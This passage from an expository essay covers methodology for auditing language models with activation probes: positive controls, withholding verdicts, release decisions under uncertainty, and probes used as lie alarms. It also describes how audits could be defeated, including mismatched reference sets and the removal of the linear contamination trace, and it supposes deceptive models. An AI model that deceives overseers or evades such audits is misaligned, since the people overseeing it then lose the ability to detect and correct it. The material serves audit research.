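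Positive controls failed in another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, which tested whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model, lies within the part of the activation space that represents moral content. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and measured how much of each lay within the space spanned by the others. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, but 5% of random directions drawn to match the activations scored above 0.557. Because known moral directions scored low, a low score for refusal would not have shown that it lies outside the moral space. The activations at that token position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap heavily with other directions.

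A positive control can also help interpret a negative result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) examines whether language models can report on their own computation. If a model fails to report an intervention on its activations, the intervention may have left no trace to report. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe to detect the intervention, and in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters the probe reached a held-out accuracy of 0.958. With shuffled labels, 95% of refitted probes scored no more than 0.125 above chance. The intervention did leave a trace in this model, so a missing signal can't explain a failure to report it.

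Sometimes the auditor can tell before the main run that no verdict is possible. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating an experiment on Llama with more prompts, and used saved results to calculate how much they would help. The interval for the quantity of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible sample would have narrowed it enough for a verdict. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the test requests, which left the intervention almost no room to increase refusals, so an auditor in this position needs different prompts.

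A rule for declining to give a verdict can be wrong. While developing the software, Braun found a bug that turned an undefined value into a failed placebo check and would have blocked legitimate audits without warning. Reblitz-Richardson's rule of thumb for rejecting token positions with few effective dimensions would have rejected one of four models where the positive control worked. An auditor should run the rules on cases with known answers and count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong verdicts.

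### Saying what remains open

Braun declines to give a verdict on WikiMIA because of the blind score. The contrast was significant in both Pythia models, and the older texts may well have been in their training data, so declining may mean withholding a correct answer. It is still right to decline, because the difference in dates could also have produced the contrast.

In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar outcome, "non-determined", for a later stage. It applies when the data are sound but fit several explanations equally well. They distinguish this from cases where the data are inadequate. In one of their examples, a deployed model's errors rise after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibrating the sensor makes the errors disappear, so the model needs no revision.

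A non-determined result should come with an experiment that could settle the question. Raynal and colleagues call an experiment weak if all the remaining explanations predict the same result, and they require researchers to record it as uninformative rather than as support. On WikiMIA, testing the probe on more texts from the same two periods would be a weak experiment, since memorisation and a change of vocabulary both predict that the probe will succeed again. Running the same probe on a model trained before the suspect texts existed would be a stronger experiment.

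The proposal's authors state that they have not validated it empirically. They outline a benchmark that would include cases with a sufficient representation, cases with bad data and cases that nobody could resolve. They would count the proposal as failing if it forced a single explanation on an unresolvable case. Nobody has reported results on this benchmark, so there is no evidence yet that the proposal leads to better judgements than ordinary diagnostics.

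*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just one. This is more informative than only saying that there is no verdict, because it also shows which explanations the evidence has ruled out. For example, if an audit uses transcripts matched for length, the remaining explanations might include deception and topic but not length. The result still depends on which explanations the researcher considers. The paper accepts that a researcher could restrict the list so that a favoured explanation wins, and asks only that the report disclose the restriction.

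Combining these proposals, an auditor can decline to give a verdict when the sets fail a check, list the explanations that remain, and name the experiment that would distinguish them. Some evidence suggests that contamination audits need this option. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran 335 evaluations of detection methods and found only 201 of the outcomes correct. One method gave false positives when the suspect and comparison sets differed in distribution, and another had too little power for sets as small as a benchmark. A blind classifier addresses the first problem and a detection floor the second, though nobody has shown how many of the 134 failures they would have caught.

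### Decisions that cannot wait

A company that must decide next week whether to release a model cannot wait for a better reference set. It can decide without a verdict by estimating the probability that the model is deceptive and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing a deceptive model would be 20 times as bad as needlessly delaying an honest one. Delay is then the better choice whenever the probability of deception is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

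If the company puts that probability at 10% before the audit, and the audit ends without a verdict, the probability stays at about 10% and the company should delay. A negative result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate lowers it to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = 0.023$$

and the company should release the model. With a power of only 20%, the same negative result lowers the probability to 8.6%, which still favours delay. The company would therefore make a costly mistake if it treated "no verdict" or a weak test as a clean result. The costs and the starting probability are hard to estimate, but a decision made without an audit depends on them as well.

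### Refusals that suit the supplier

A developer who expects an unwelcome finding could supply a reference set that differs from the suspect data in style or date. The blind classifier would then separate the sets, and the auditor would have to withhold a verdict. This calls for a rule about who bears the consequences when there is no verdict. An auditor could also abuse the option to withhold a verdict by finding a fault in the data only after seeing an awkward result. Setting the conditions for withholding a verdict in advance limits this abuse.

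Financial auditors have long faced this problem, and International Standard on Auditing 705 distinguishes an adverse opinion from a disclaimer of opinion. Auditors give an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to conclude that errors in the accounts are material and pervasive. They disclaim an opinion when they could not obtain enough evidence and any undetected errors could be material and pervasive. The report must give the reasons. If the company's management restricts the auditors' access, they ask it to lift the restriction. If it refuses, they inform the people who oversee management. In serious cases they withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion if they can't withdraw.

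An auditor's disclaimer of opinion is bad news for a company because lenders and regulators expect an opinion, so managers have little to gain from withholding records. A neural network audit that ends without a verdict has no such consequence unless someone creates one, for example by agreeing beforehand that a model stays out of a sensitive use until the developer supplies adequate data. The auditor should also report whether they asked for a better reference set and who chose the one used. The comparison is limited because accountants have established practice on what counts as sufficient evidence, while the thresholds for probing are still individual researchers' proposals.

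Braun warns that a developer who cooperates with an audit could still avoid a finding by removing the linear trace of contamination from the activations while keeping most of the benefit to the score. The audit would then produce a negative result that looks clean. A detection floor measured with planted effects would not reveal the manipulation if the auditor planted them after the developer had removed the trace. Braun therefore does not offer the method for use against a developer who is trying to defeat it.

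### Probes as alarms

A probe used only as an alarm needs no control for length or wording, because its operator claims only that its error rates are acceptable. If the probe catches most lies and flags few honest answers, the operator can send the flagged answers to a reviewer without knowing what the probe responds to. A smoke detector is similarly useful even though it also reacts to toast.

Using a probe as an alarm requires error rates that apply to the answers it will see. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' matched test, the probe caught 94% of false denials and flagged 3% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie and these rates carried over to ordinary use, the probe would flag about 3,090 of every 100,000 answers, of which 94 would be lies. Reviewers would read about 33 answers for each lie they found. That may be worthwhile if a review takes a few seconds, but a flag alone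 would be a poor basis for accusing a user or retraining a model.

The operator can measure false alarms by reading flagged answers, but misses are much harder to measure. In this example, six lies would remain among nearly 97,000 unflagged answers, or about one in 16,000, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. The operator would have to insert known lies, and the measured miss rate would depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

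The error rates also change when the answers change. If the model began to write longer honest answers, for example, the invented length probe's error rates would change, and the operator couldn't tell this from the original rates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point to researchers who judge explanations only by their usefulness. It argues that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it lacks a null comparison or an estimate of error. An operator can therefore use an alarm without an explanation if they keep remeasuring its error rates, and controls for the likely cues indicate which changes should prompt a new measurement.

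### A model report

For example, in the invented audit of 400 transcripts, the auditor matched the two groups on length by discarding transcripts, which left 90 in each group, or about 45% of the total. The results below are also invented, but they are consistent with one another.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Activations at one layer, chosen on other data, separate deceptive from honest transcripts of equal length |
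| Smallest effect that matters | Balanced accuracy of 0.55, fixed before the test |
| Data | 90 deceptive and 90 honest transcripts, matched on length; the developer supplied both sets |
| Result | 100 of 180 correct, or 0.556 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.63), p = 0.09 |
| Detection floor | 0.59 at 80% power; the test detected a planted effect of that size in 79 of 100 runs |
| Blind classifier | 0.54 on the matched transcripts (0.47 to 0.62), against a margin of 0.52 |
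| Random halves of the honest set | 11 of 200 p-values below 0.05, where about 10 would occur by chance |
| Explanations that remain | Deception, wording or topic, chance |
| Outcome | No verdict |
| Until the case reopens | A person reviews the model's answers in the uses agreed before the audit |

The result is not significant, so there is no finding. It is not a negative result either, because the floor of 0.59 is above the 0.55 that the auditor had named as important. If the auditor had named 0.60 instead, the floor would have been low enough, but the blind classifier would still have ruled out a negative result. Its interval reaches 0.62, so a difference in wording could have hidden an effect or produced one.

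The report should say what data the auditor would need to revisit the question. Lowering the floor to 0.55 takes about 620 matched transcripts. If matching discards transcripts at the same rate as before, the auditor would have to collect about 1,370, although it would be more efficient to ask for honest and deceptive answers of the same length from the start. The blind check still needs about 2,400 matched texts. Collecting true and false answers to the same questions under the same prompt would remove most differences in topic.

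Trying another probe or another layer on the same 180 transcripts would not be enough to reopen the case.
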